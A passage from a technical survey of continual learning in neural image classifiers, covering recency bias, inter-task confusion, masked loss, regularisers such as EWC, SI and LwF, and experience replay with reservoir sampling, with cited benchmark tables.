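With a shared head, the network develops recency bias, a tendency to assign images to the most recently learned classes. Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, traced it to this gradient. They trained a network on ImageNet in ten tasks of 100 classes, with 100 passes per task, 10,000 stored images and a penalty that kept its outputs close to those of the previous network. The network was still heavily biased towards the last task when it classified images of earlier tasks. They also tested each network on images of the next task, whose classes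 it had not yet learned. It assigned most of them to the latest task it had learned, so the bias isn't limited to images of earlier tasks. *Label Mapping Neural Networks with Response Consolidation for Class Incremental Learning* (2019) had already named the problem softmax suppression and treated it as separate from forgetting. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, divide the gradient of a new image into a part that teaches the new task and a part that suppresses old outputs. They argue that a penalty on the weights cannot cancel the second part.

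### Which task, and which class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability that an image x belongs to class j of task k as a product:

$$P(k, j \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x)$$

The probability of a class given an image is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of the class given the image and its task, which is all a model has to predict in task-incremental learning. The second is the probability of the task given the image, which a task label would supply.

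In an ordinary softmax over all classes, the probability of a class is the probability of its task times the probability of the class given that task. The first factor is the sum of the probabilities of the task's classes, and the second is a softmax over that task's logits alone. Adding the same number to every logit of a task changes the first factor but not the second. Suppression lowers all the old logits, though not equally, so it mostly harms the task factor.

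Suppose a network picks the right class 95% of the time when it is given the task, and the right task 60% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy without being given the task is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. Otherwise, it can be anywhere from 55% to 60%. In the independent case, perfect accuracy within tasks would raise the total only to 60%, while raising task accuracy to 80% would raise it to 76%.

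The theorem concerns the loss on a single image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an image with probabilities 0.95 and 0.60 has losses of 0.05 and 0.51, and a class-incremental loss of 0.56. Kim and colleagues prove that if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss at most δ, the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ. Conversely, a model with a class-incremental loss of at most η (here a bound, not the learning rate) must contain a within-task predictor and a task predictor, each with a loss of at most η. Low within-task and task losses are therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low class-incremental loss.

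The proof assumes that no image belongs to two classes of the same task, or to two tasks. A photograph of a dog in a car breaks the second assumption if the stream teaches dogs and cars in different tasks. The theorem describes a model after training, so it holds whether training took one pass or many, but it doesn't explain how to train a good task predictor. Kim and colleagues show that a good detector for each task, one that recognises images from outside that task, would be enough for good task prediction. They built class-incremental methods by combining such detectors with task-incremental methods. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, object that standard detectors ignore useful information available to a class-incremental learner, namely its replay buffer and the other tasks it has learned.

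### Classes the network never compared

The task factor can also be weak without suppression, if the network never learned features that separate classes from different tasks. For example, if the first task contains red squares and blue squares, and the second contains red circles and blue circles, colour is enough to solve either task. A network can learn both perfectly without representing shape, and it then can't tell a red square from a red circle, even though it has forgotten nothing. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2021) use an example of this kind, and call colour an intra-task feature and shape a cross-task feature. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call the problem inter-task confusion and list it separately from recency bias.

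In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) prove that a classifier with N classes is equivalent to one binary classifier for every pair of classes. If one task contains cats and dogs and another contains rabbits and ducks, there are six pairs, but sequential training covers only cat–dog and rabbit–duck. The share of pairs that the network never trains on grows quickly with the number of tasks. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks of ten classes, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs (91%) contain classes from different tasks.

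Their Infeasibility Theorem states that a model that minimises all the within-task losses together, and so has no forgetting, is still not optimal for class-incremental learning. The theorem assumes that the within-task loss and the full loss are "incompatible", meaning by definition that they have different minima. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, and the theorem does not show how large the shortfall is. A network might learn to represent shape even though colour would be enough within each task, and then the shortfall would be small.

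A generative classifier avoids the missing comparisons altogether. It models what the images of each class look like, and labels a new image with the class whose model gives it the highest likelihood. Training on one class needs no images of any other. Khademi Nori and Kim report the following class-incremental accuracies, with five tasks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, using the training settings of an earlier study by van de Ven and colleagues:

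| Method | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Generative classifier | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| Joint training | 82.1% | 54.1% |

The generative classifier grows with each new class and never overwrites an old one, so it avoids forgetting as well as confusion, and the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gain. The generative classifier also trails joint training by 26 points on CIFAR-10. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) repeats the test with recent image generators on ten ImageNet classes in two tasks, with at least 1,000 passes over the data. Ordinary classifiers trained on one task after the other forgot severely and the generative ones did well, but each task had its own generative model, so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

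### Updating only the classes present

Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, proposed a way to remove suppression without storing any data. They called it the labels trick, and it is also known as the masked loss. The network still has one shared head and still chooses among all classes at test time. During training, the sum in the softmax runs only over $C_{\text{cur}}$, the classes present in the current batch:

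$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in C_{\text{cur}}} e^{z_j}}$$

In the example with one old class and two new ones, this gives the same updates as separate heads, and the old logit no longer moves. The method needs no extra information, because the batch labels already show which classes are present.

However, the masked loss doesn't compare old classes with new ones. Adding the same number to every logit of a task leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't make logits from different tasks comparable. Suppose an image of a cat gets logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog from the first task, and 5 for rabbit and 4 for duck from the second. The network can separate cats from dogs and rabbits from ducks perfectly and still call this cat a rabbit. Subtracting 3 from the rabbit and duck logits would correct the answer, but subtracting a constant can't help if the backbone gives cats and rabbits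 the same features.

The accuracy gained with the masked loss therefore suggests how much suppression was reducing accuracy. Zeno and colleagues used four passes per task on Split MNIST. The other rows come from Khademi Nori and Kim.

| Benchmark | Ordinary loss | Masked loss | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, plain gradient descent | 19.5% | 52.7% | 97.5% |
| Split MNIST, Adam optimiser | 19.7% | 37.5% | 97.5% |
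| Split MNIST, Khademi Nori and Kim | 19.9% | 33.0% | 98.2% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 18.7% | 19.2% | 82.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 23.4% | 54.1% |

The gain ranges from almost nothing to 33 points, and on Split MNIST it depends heavily on the optimiser. In every row, most of the gap to training on all the data remains. Zeno and colleagues attribute the remaining error entirely to wrong task predictions. That claim is too strong, because the backbone still changes and the network can still forget how to tell apart the classes within an old task.

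Masana and colleagues measured this forgetting on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with a network trained from random weights and many passes over each task. Without task labels at test time, accuracy was 7.9% with the ordinary loss and 10.1% with the masked one. With task labels, the masked network reached only 38.3%, so forgetting within tasks had already caused it to misclassify most test images. Any image that the network classifies correctly among all 100 classes it also classifies correctly among the ten of its own task, so it got about 26% of the images it could classify with a task label right without one.

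These results also weaken a conjecture by Khademi Nori and Kim that a model trained only on within-task distinctions can't exceed 100/T per cent accuracy over T tasks. The masked loss trains only on within-task distinctions, yet it reached 33.0% on Split MNIST and 23.4% on Split CIFAR-100, where the ceilings would be 20% and 10%. Khademi Nori and Kim class the labels trick as bias correction, so they don't count it against the conjecture. But 100/T per cent is also the most a network can score if it assigns every image to the latest task, so the ceiling probably reflects suppression of earlier classes more than missing comparisons between tasks.

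In a single-pass stream, a small batch can omit some of the current task's classes, so the masked loss skips some comparisons within the task. For example, if a task has ten classes and each batch holds ten random images, a batch contains about 6.5 of the classes on average. A batch with only one class gives a loss of zero, and the network learns nothing from it. Including all of the task's classes in the loss avoids this, but the learner must then keep track of which classes belong to the task.

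Masking can also lower accuracy on the new task. Kim, Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Revisiting Softmax Masking*, added it to experience replay on Split MNIST in an offline setting, and class-incremental accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.0%. But masking lowered accuracy when they combined it with a replay method that also stores the network's old logits. They suggest that the stored logits carried errors forward, and that the network could learn to distinguish old classes from new ones only from the few images in the buffer. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, mask the loss on incoming images in the single-pass setting and rely on replay to compare old and new classes.

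### How much the missing comparisons cost

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested how much accuracy a network loses when it never learns cross-task features, which separate the classes of different tasks. They trained two versions of the same network on CIFAR-100, from random weights, with many passes over each task and replay of stored images. One version used a softmax over all the classes seen so far, so it could learn cross-task features. The other used a separate softmax for each task's classes, so its loss did not reward them. After each task, they froze both backbones and retrained the heads on an equal number of stored images from every class, with all classes in the softmax. This removed most of the recency bias from both heads, so the remaining difference in accuracy comes from the features.

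| Tasks | Stored images per class | Features trained across tasks | Features trained within tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% | −1.0 |
| | 10 | 31.5% | 27.4% | +4.1 |
| | 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% | +5.8 |
| | All | 66.8% | 56.6% | +10.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 12.5% | 15.1% | −2.6 |
| | 20 | 34.2% | 26.8% | +7.4 |
| | All | 67.0% | 51.8% | +15.2 |

With all the data available, the missing comparisons lowered accuracy by about 10 points over ten tasks and 15 points over 20 tasks, as one would expect if shorter tasks leave more pairs of classes uncompared. But the network whose features had been trained only within tasks reached 56.6% once it had a new head. Features that separate the classes of one task evidently also help considerably to separate them from the classes of other tasks.

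With 20 stored images per class and ten tasks, the network trained across tasks was 26.2 points short of what it reached with all the data. Better cross-task features would close at most 4.4 points of that gap, because replay had already recovered 5.8 of the 10.2 points available from them. For the other 21.8 points, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues point to weaker features within each task, because accuracy with task labels also rose as they stored more images. They didn't isolate this cause, since a larger buffer also gave the retrained head more examples to fit. They also found that missing cross-task features explained the smaller part of the gap on 100 ImageNet classes in 25 tasks.

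With only five stored images per class, training across tasks did slightly worse than training within them. Such a small number of old images can hardly offset the effect of training on a whole task of new ones, and retraining the head can't repair the resulting damage to the backbone. Comparing old and new classes helps only when there are enough old images, which matters for online learners because their buffers are often small.

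All these experiments made many passes over the data, so the proportions may differ in a stream seen once. In *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023) argue that in such streams too, learning the boundary between old and new classes is a separate problem from forgetting, and that replay only partly solves it because the buffer holds so few images.

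The harm from missing comparisons also depends on how alike the classes are. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) used CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, to examine a method that keeps the old features and adds new ones for each task. The network still mistook old species for new ones, and did so more often when the two were similar. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025) tries to prevent overlap between old and new classes by reserving a separate region of the feature space for each task before the network has seen its classes.

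## Regularisers that store no past data

Regularisers need no old images because they protect earlier tasks by adding a penalty to the loss for changing the weights or the network's outputs. If a weight update harms an old task in proportion to the curvature of that task's loss, a weight penalty should be larger where that curvature is high.

### From Bayes' rule to a spring on every weight

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For an old task A and a new task B, Bayes' rule gives

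$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term is the posterior after task A, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. It contains everything task A contributes, so a learner that had it exactly could discard the old images without losing any information.

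Nobody can compute that posterior for a real network. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of the old task. Minus the logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it in full:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta^*_A) + \text{constant}$$

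F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of products of gradients of the network's log-probabilities. Near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, but computing it requires only first derivatives, and the curvature it gives is never negative.

The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. A small network for MNIST, with two hidden layers of 400 units, has about 478,000 weights and therefore a Fisher matrix of about 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

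$$F_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\sum_y p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

During the new task, the network then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more. The derivation gives λ = 1 for two tasks of equal size, but in practice researchers tune it.

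Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Permuted MNIST with 20 to 100 passes over each task. The network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in error. Every task contained all ten digits, so the network could not learn to suppress classes absent from the current task. They also trained agents on sequences of ten Atari games. Without EWC, the agents never learned to play more than one game. With it, they learned several but didn't perform as well as ten separately trained networks.

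### What the diagonal keeps and what it loses

EWC solves the earlier two-weight example exactly. The old loss, ½(w₁ − 1)², has curvature 1 along $w_1$ and 0 along $w_2$, so the loss during the new task becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2$$

Both terms are zero only at (1, −2), so gradient descent reaches the shared solution for any positive λ, whereas unprotected training stopped at (0, −1). If the penalty were equally strong on both weights, training with λ = 1 would instead stop at (1/3, −2/3), where each task has a loss of 0.22. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same compromise on Permuted MNIST, where a uniform penalty limited forgetting of the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly.

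The example suits EWC perfectly because the old loss is quadratic, training has reached its minimum, and its curvature is aligned with the individual weights. Real networks satisfy none of these conditions exactly. To remove the alignment, let the old loss be ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and the new one ½(w₁ − w₂ − 3)². The model again starts at (1, 0), and the shared solution is now (2, −1). Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the old loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent moves this way and solves both tasks. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix is (1, 1), which does not reveal this direction. With λ = 1, EWC stops at (5/3, −2/3) with a loss of 0.22 on the new task, so the penalty has blocked a third of a movement that would not have harmed the old task.

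The Fisher diagonal can also miss weights that matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one Atari game and then added noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal does carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did as much harm as noise concentrated on low values. They concluded that EWC is overconfident that some weights are unimportant, and called its reliance on a single point estimate a significant weakness.

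### Online EWC

With a third task, the original EWC adds a second penalty centred on the weights at the end of the second task, and so on. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, credit Ferenc Huszár with pointing out that a stricter reading of the Bayesian argument needs only one penalty. The weights at the end of the second task already reflect the first, because the network learned them under the first task's penalty. The approximate posterior therefore has its centre at the latest weights, and its curvature is the sum of the Fisher matrices so far. Online EWC uses this single penalty and lets old contributions decay:

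$$\tilde F^{(k)}_i = \gamma\, \tilde F^{(k-1)}_i + F^{(k)}_i, \qquad \gamma \le 1$$

The storage no longer grows with the number of tasks, but the sum of Fisher values does. Suppose every task needs the same weight, with the same curvature but a different ideal value. With λ = 1 and no decay, the Kth task moves the weight 1/K of the way from its current value to the task's own ideal. After K tasks, the weight is at the average of all the ideal values, which is also where joint training would put it. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar decline for EWC on a network of fixed size, where the share of new information that the weights can absorb falls as a power of the number of tasks. With γ = 0.9, the fraction of the way that each new task moves the single weight levels off at about 9%, but the influence of old tasks fades.

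### Synaptic intelligence

Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance during training instead of after it. At each step it multiplies the change in a weight by minus the gradient for that weight, which estimates how much the change lowered the loss. It adds these products up over the whole task:

$$\omega_i = \sum_t \big(\theta_i[t] - \theta_i[t-1]\big)\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)$$

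At the end of the task, SI divides $\omega_i$ by the squared total change in the weight, plus a small constant ξ that prevents division by zero:

$$\Omega_i = \sum_k \frac{\omega^{(k)}_i}{\big(\Delta^{(k)}_i\big)^2 + \xi}$$

$\Omega_i$ is a drop in loss divided by a squared distance, so it has the units of a curvature and replaces the Fisher value in a single penalty centred on the latest weights.

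SI can solve the two-weight example too. If the model learned the old task by moving $w_1$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, the loss fell by 0.5. With ξ = 0.1, the value that van de Ven and Tolias use, the importance of $w_1$ is 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.45. The importance of $w_2$ is zero because it had no gradient, and the penalised loss again has its only minimum at (1, −2). But the estimate depends on the path. If $w_1$ had started at 0.9, its importance would have been only 0.045, although the old loss has the same curvature in both cases. SI therefore gives little protection to weights that were already close to a good value when the task began.

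### Learning without Forgetting

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in what the network outputs and lets the weights go where they like. Before each new task, the learner saves a copy of the network. For every new image x, the saved copy produces probabilities for the old classes, and the training program adds a penalty when the current network's probabilities drift away from them:

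$$L_{\text{LwF}} = -\sum_{o \in \text{old}} \hat p^{\,T}(o \mid x)\, \log p^{\,T}(o \mid x)$$

Here $\hat p$ comes from the saved copy and p from the network in training. The superscript T is a temperature that divides all logits before the softmax. The usual temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities, so logits of 3 and 1 give 73% and 27% instead of 88% and 12%. This gives small probabilities more influence on the loss.

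Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses no old images, so its success depends on how much information the new images provide about the old function. Photographs of one set of objects activate many of the features needed for another set. On Permuted MNIST, however, the images of different tasks have nothing in common, and LwF reduced accuracy. With ten tasks, about 11 passes over each and task labels at test time, van de Ven and Tolias measured 69.8% for LwF and 81.8% for sequential training.

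In class-incremental training, the penalty counters the suppression of old classes by pushing their logits back up when new images lower them, but this interferes with learning the new classes. If the temperature is ignored, the combined loss on a new image is lowest when the network's probabilities are a mixture of the correct label and the saved copy's output. Van de Ven and Tolias gave the correct label a weight of 1/K during the Kth task, so by the fifth task this mixture assigned 80% of the probability on every new image to the old classes. An old class to which the saved copy gave more than a quarter of its probability would then outrank the correct one. For their 2022 journal version, van de Ven and colleagues weighted the penalty less heavily than in an earlier implementation, and LwF's accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 rose substantially.

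### What a stream may not supply

All four methods are among those that need task boundaries. The table lists what each one keeps and what else it requires.

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Also requires |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and Fisher values for each task | Task boundaries, a further pass over the task's data, training that has converged |
| Online EWC | One set of weights, one running sum of Fisher values | The same as EWC |
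| SI | One set of weights, one importance value per weight | Task boundaries |
| LwF | A copy of the previous network | Task boundaries, new images that resemble the old ones |

EWC needs a further pass over a task's images to compute its Fisher values, but in a stream those images are no longer available when the task ends. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes replacing the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep for each weight. In three task-incremental tests, EWC did slightly better with this average than with the Fisher values.

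Relaxing the need for task boundaries is easier than removing it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents, recomputes the Fisher values every 10,000 steps, so it needs no information about task boundaries. However, the anchor weights may then come from the middle of a task.

Convergence matters because the Laplace approximation has no slope term, so it assumes that the old loss is flat at the anchor. Suppose the two-weight model saw too little data in a single pass and reached only $w_1$ = 0.8 before the new task arrived. EWC would then end at (0.8, −1.8), which solves the new task but leaves the old loss at 0.02. The penalty preserves the remaining error along with what the model learned. Further training could have corrected this error if the old images were still available.

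The strength λ also has to be chosen. Van de Ven and Tolias ran the whole sequence with many values and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test sets of all tasks, to give the regularisers their best chance. They point out that any such search breaks the rule that a learner visits each task once. The search also isn't possible on a real stream, which can't be rerun.

### One comparison under three test conditions

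The 2019 study compared the methods on Split MNIST, with two hidden layers of 400 units, about 21 passes over each task and 20 repetitions of each experiment. The 2022 version added Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with about 256 passes per task and ten repetitions. Its convolutional layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10, stayed frozen throughout. Only two fully connected layers of 2,000 units and the head learned the new tasks, so the regularisers had no convolutional features to protect. These are the accuracies, with Split MNIST from 2019 and Split CIFAR-100 from 2022:

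| Method | MNIST, task-inc. | MNIST, domain-inc. | MNIST, class-inc. | CIFAR-100, task-inc. | CIFAR-100, domain-inc. | CIFAR-100, class-inc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Online EWC | 99.1% | 64.3% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| SI | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
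| LwF | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

With task labels, the regularisers worked. On Split CIFAR-100, EWC recovered about 15 of the 17 points that sequential training lost. Earlier studies had reported that EWC did badly even on task-incremental Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute the difference to λ, for which their best values were several orders of magnitude larger than the usual ones. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients, and therefore the Fisher values, almost vanish by the end of a task, and only a huge λ compensates.

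Task-incremental accuracy near that of joint training is a modest achievement, though, because separate networks can also reach it. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the same number of weights among ten networks, one per task, and these reached 76.8% on Split CIFAR-100, slightly more than EWC and SI. Of the methods in the table, only LwF did better, which suggests that, besides limiting forgetting, it let learning on one task improve accuracy on others.

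The weight penalties failed without task labels, scoring 20.0% in the class-incremental test on Split MNIST, no better than sequential training. In the 2022 repeat, EWC scored 20.6% and SI 21.2%. Poor tuning can hardly explain these scores, because the experimenters chose λ on the test data. LwF did somewhat better on Split MNIST and much better on Split CIFAR-100, though its accuracy there was still only about half that of joint training. In the 2019 study, replaying a single stored example per class beat EWC, online EWC and SI in the class-incremental test.

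Van de Ven and colleagues attribute the failure to missing comparisons between old and new classes, and they think a regulariser can't supply those comparisons.

### The argument that no weight penalty can work

de Haan and colleagues go further and argue that the failure is built into weight penalties, however well they estimate curvature. Their argument runs as follows.

1. With a shared head, the gradient for a new image x contains, besides the part that teaches the new classes, the interference that suppresses the old ones:

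$$G(x) = \sum_{c \in \text{old}} p_c(x)\, \nabla_\theta z_c(x)$$

2. The interference depends on the image, through its probabilities and through the units it activates. Different new images therefore produce different vectors G(x).
3. A weight penalty depends only on the weights. At any given setting of the weights, its gradient is one vector, the same for every image.
4. One vector cannot equal −G(x) for two images whose interference differs, so a weight penalty cannot cancel the interference on every image.
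5. The training program adds the penalty's gradient after the teaching part and the interference have merged into one sum. The penalty can therefore resist the sum, but it can't single out the interference.

A better estimate of the old task's curvature changes the vector that the penalty contributes, but every step of the argument still holds.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained a network on two tasks of Split MNIST with a shared head. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the complete Fisher matrix. They compared plain gradient descent, EWC with only the diagonal of that matrix, EWC with the full matrix, and a method of their own. All four methods started the second task from the same weights, and the researchers matched the training so that each reached 90% accuracy on the new task after the same number of steps.

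The diagonal approximated the full Fisher matrix poorly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, it scored about 0.09, and a matrix that treats all weights alike scored 0.01. Accordingly, the old task's loss rose most under plain gradient descent, less under EWC, and least with the full matrix. But in all three cases, even with the full matrix, the loss over all the classes together fell at first and then rose once the interference outgrew the progress on the new task.

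### Objections

Steps 1 to 4 are sound, but they rule out only cancelling the gradient on every image, which a learner doesn't need. Even without a penalty, individual images still have nonzero gradients at a minimum of the average loss, and these average to zero. With a penalty, training stops where the penalty's gradient balances the average gradient over the new images, interference included, as de Haan and colleagues state in a corollary in their appendix. They write that the remaining variation between images continues to suppress the old outputs, but the proof doesn't establish this, because variation around an average has no net direction. The argument leaves open whether a weight penalty can hold back the average interference.

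The test with the full Fisher matrix is stronger evidence, because missing off-diagonal entries can't explain the outcome. It still relies on the Laplace approximation, which describes the old loss only near the old weights. Take an image of an old class with a logit of 5 for its own class and −5 for a new one. The new class has a probability of about 0.00005, and the Fisher value of its logit is about as small. If training on the new task raises that logit by 15, to 10, the quadratic penalty for the change is about 0.005. The true loss on the image rises from almost zero to about 5, and the network now mislabels it. Using the full matrix doesn't prevent this error, which comes from applying the curvature at the old weights far away from them. De Haan and colleagues observe that stored curvature goes out of date as the weights move, and that earlier researchers blamed the failure on this.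 Their experiment fits that explanation as well as it fits their own.

A weight penalty has also done much better than the argument implies it should. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) address the small Fisher values that forced van de Ven and Tolias to use extreme settings. For a weight in the output head for class k, the importance is proportional to $(p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, this factor is 0.01, and at 0.999 it is one millionth. EWC therefore gives the least protection where the network has learned most thoroughly. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of all logits while computing the importance values, so the correct class has a probability near zero and the factor for its weights is close to 1.

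They trained networks from random weights on CIFAR-100 split into five equal tasks, with 200 passes over the first task and 180 over each later one. Class-incremental accuracy rose from 17.8% with ordinary EWC to 46.9% with the remedy. Each task supplies 20% of the test images, so the network must have correctly classified images from at least three tasks. The penalty is still a fixed function of the weights, the kind de Haan and colleagues' argument covers. The improvement shows that the quality of the importance estimate matters, but accuracy fell to 29.4% with ten tasks and 18.0% with 20, so the remedy doesn't make weight penalties good at class-incremental learning. The gain might be smaller in a single pass, since a network that has seen each image once is less confident and its Fisher values shrink less.

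The argument does not apply to LwF, because LwF's penalty depends on the image. It also does not apply to Equilibrium Fisher Control, the method that de Haan and colleagues propose. This method starts from EWC's diagonal Fisher values but turns the penalty into a signal for each unit, proportional to the activity of that unit's inputs on the current image. The signal is strong only when the image activates connections that mattered for the old task. A second signal pushes the network's activity towards the correct answer against this resistance. The weights change only once the two signals balance, and they change to reduce the effort needed to reach the correct answer next time.

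On class-incremental Split MNIST, with 20 passes over each of the five tasks, the results were:

| Method | Old images stored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | None | 19.3% |
| EWC | None | 19.8% |
| Online EWC | None | 20.2% |
| SI | None | 19.7% |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control | None | 51.4% |
| DER++, a replay method | 200 | 71.1% |
| Joint training | All | 98.2% |

Online EWC assigned nearly every image to the latest task, whereas Equilibrium Fisher Control confused classes in both directions. A learner that stores no images can therefore avoid collapsing onto the latest task, even if de Haan and colleagues are right about why weight penalties can't. Equilibrium Fisher Control's relative advantage was much smaller on the harder of their two other benchmarks, both of which used a frozen pretrained backbone.

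The 200 images in the replay buffer added another 20 points, and using them takes little compute. Equilibrium Fisher Control has to run the network back and forth many times for each learning step. De Haan and colleagues say that it doesn't scale well to larger networks and that it adds several settings to tune. It also still needs the old task's diagonal Fisher values, which go out of date as the weights move, as they do in EWC.

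## How a replay buffer works

A replay buffer puts old images back into the loss, which counters the suppression of old classes and lets the network train on old and new classes together. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a study of language models, shows why it matters that the old examples enter the training data. The standard loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data. If those data contain only new examples, the model at that minimum gives the old ones no weight, even if it has room for both. Mixing old knowledge into the model's side of the formula does not change the minimum.

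### Experience replay, batch by batch

Experience replay (ER) is the basic method. In the form that Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tested, the learner does four things for every batch of the stream:

1. Receive ten new images.
2. Draw ten images at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on the 20 images together.
4. Update the buffer with the new images and discard those that get no place in it.

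The ten images from the buffer can include images of the current task, since these enter the buffer too. Suppose the stream has delivered $N_{\text{past}}$ images of earlier tasks and $N_{\text{cur}}$ of the current one, and the buffer holds a random sample of them all. A step then uses $10\,N_{\text{past}}/(N_{\text{past}}+N_{\text{cur}})$ old images on average. At the end of the second of 20 equal tasks, a step uses 5 old images and 15 new ones. At the end of the last task, it uses 9.5 old and 10.5 new, but the old images are spread over 19 tasks, which leaves a bias toward the new classes.

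ER trains repeatedly on the images it keeps in its buffer, so it is a single-pass method only for the images it discards. With a buffer of 1,000 images and a stream of 50,000, an image that enters the buffer in the first batch and stays until the end is used in more than 50 training steps. The extra computation takes little time, because a graphics processor handles 20 images almost as fast as 10. On Split CIFAR-100, training took 116 seconds with ER, 87 with sequential training and 159 with EWC.

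### Reservoir sampling

A buffer with M places is full after the first M images, and the learner then needs a rule for which images to keep. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniformly random sample of all the images seen so far, without needing to know how long the stream will be. When the nth image arrives after that, the program draws a whole number r uniformly at random from 1 to n. If r is at most M, the new image replaces the one in place r. Otherwise the program discards the new image.

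After n images, each of them is in the buffer with probability M/n. The proof is by induction on n.

- **Start.** After M images, all of them are in the buffer, and M/M = 1.
- **Step.** Assume the claim holds after n images. Image n + 1 enters the buffer if the draw hits one of the M places out of n + 1 possible numbers, which has probability M/(n + 1). An older image in the buffer loses its place only if the draw hits exactly that place, so it stays with probability n/(n + 1). The probability that an older image is in the buffer after the step is therefore

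$$\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{M}{n+1}$$

which is the same as for the new image.

With 1,000 places in the buffer and the 50,000 images of Split CIFAR-100, each image has a 2% probability of being in the buffer at the end of training, so the buffer then holds about 10 of the 500 images in each class. After the first of 20 tasks, it holds about 200 images for each of the five classes seen so far, but images from later classes gradually replace most of these.

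Ten images per class is only an average, and the count for a given class typically varies by about three either way. This matters more in smaller buffers: with an average of one place per class, about 37% of classes end the stream with no images. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving the same number of places for every class and keeping the latest images of each. But this requires knowing the number of classes in advance, and most places stay empty during the early tasks. Reservoir sampling needs neither the number of classes nor the task boundaries. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a hybrid that starts with reservoir sampling and switches to equal places per class once any old class is down to one image. It did at least as well as either method alone throughout the stream. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that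 forgetting also depends significantly on whether the buffer holds images the network learned quickly or slowly.

### Counting the memory

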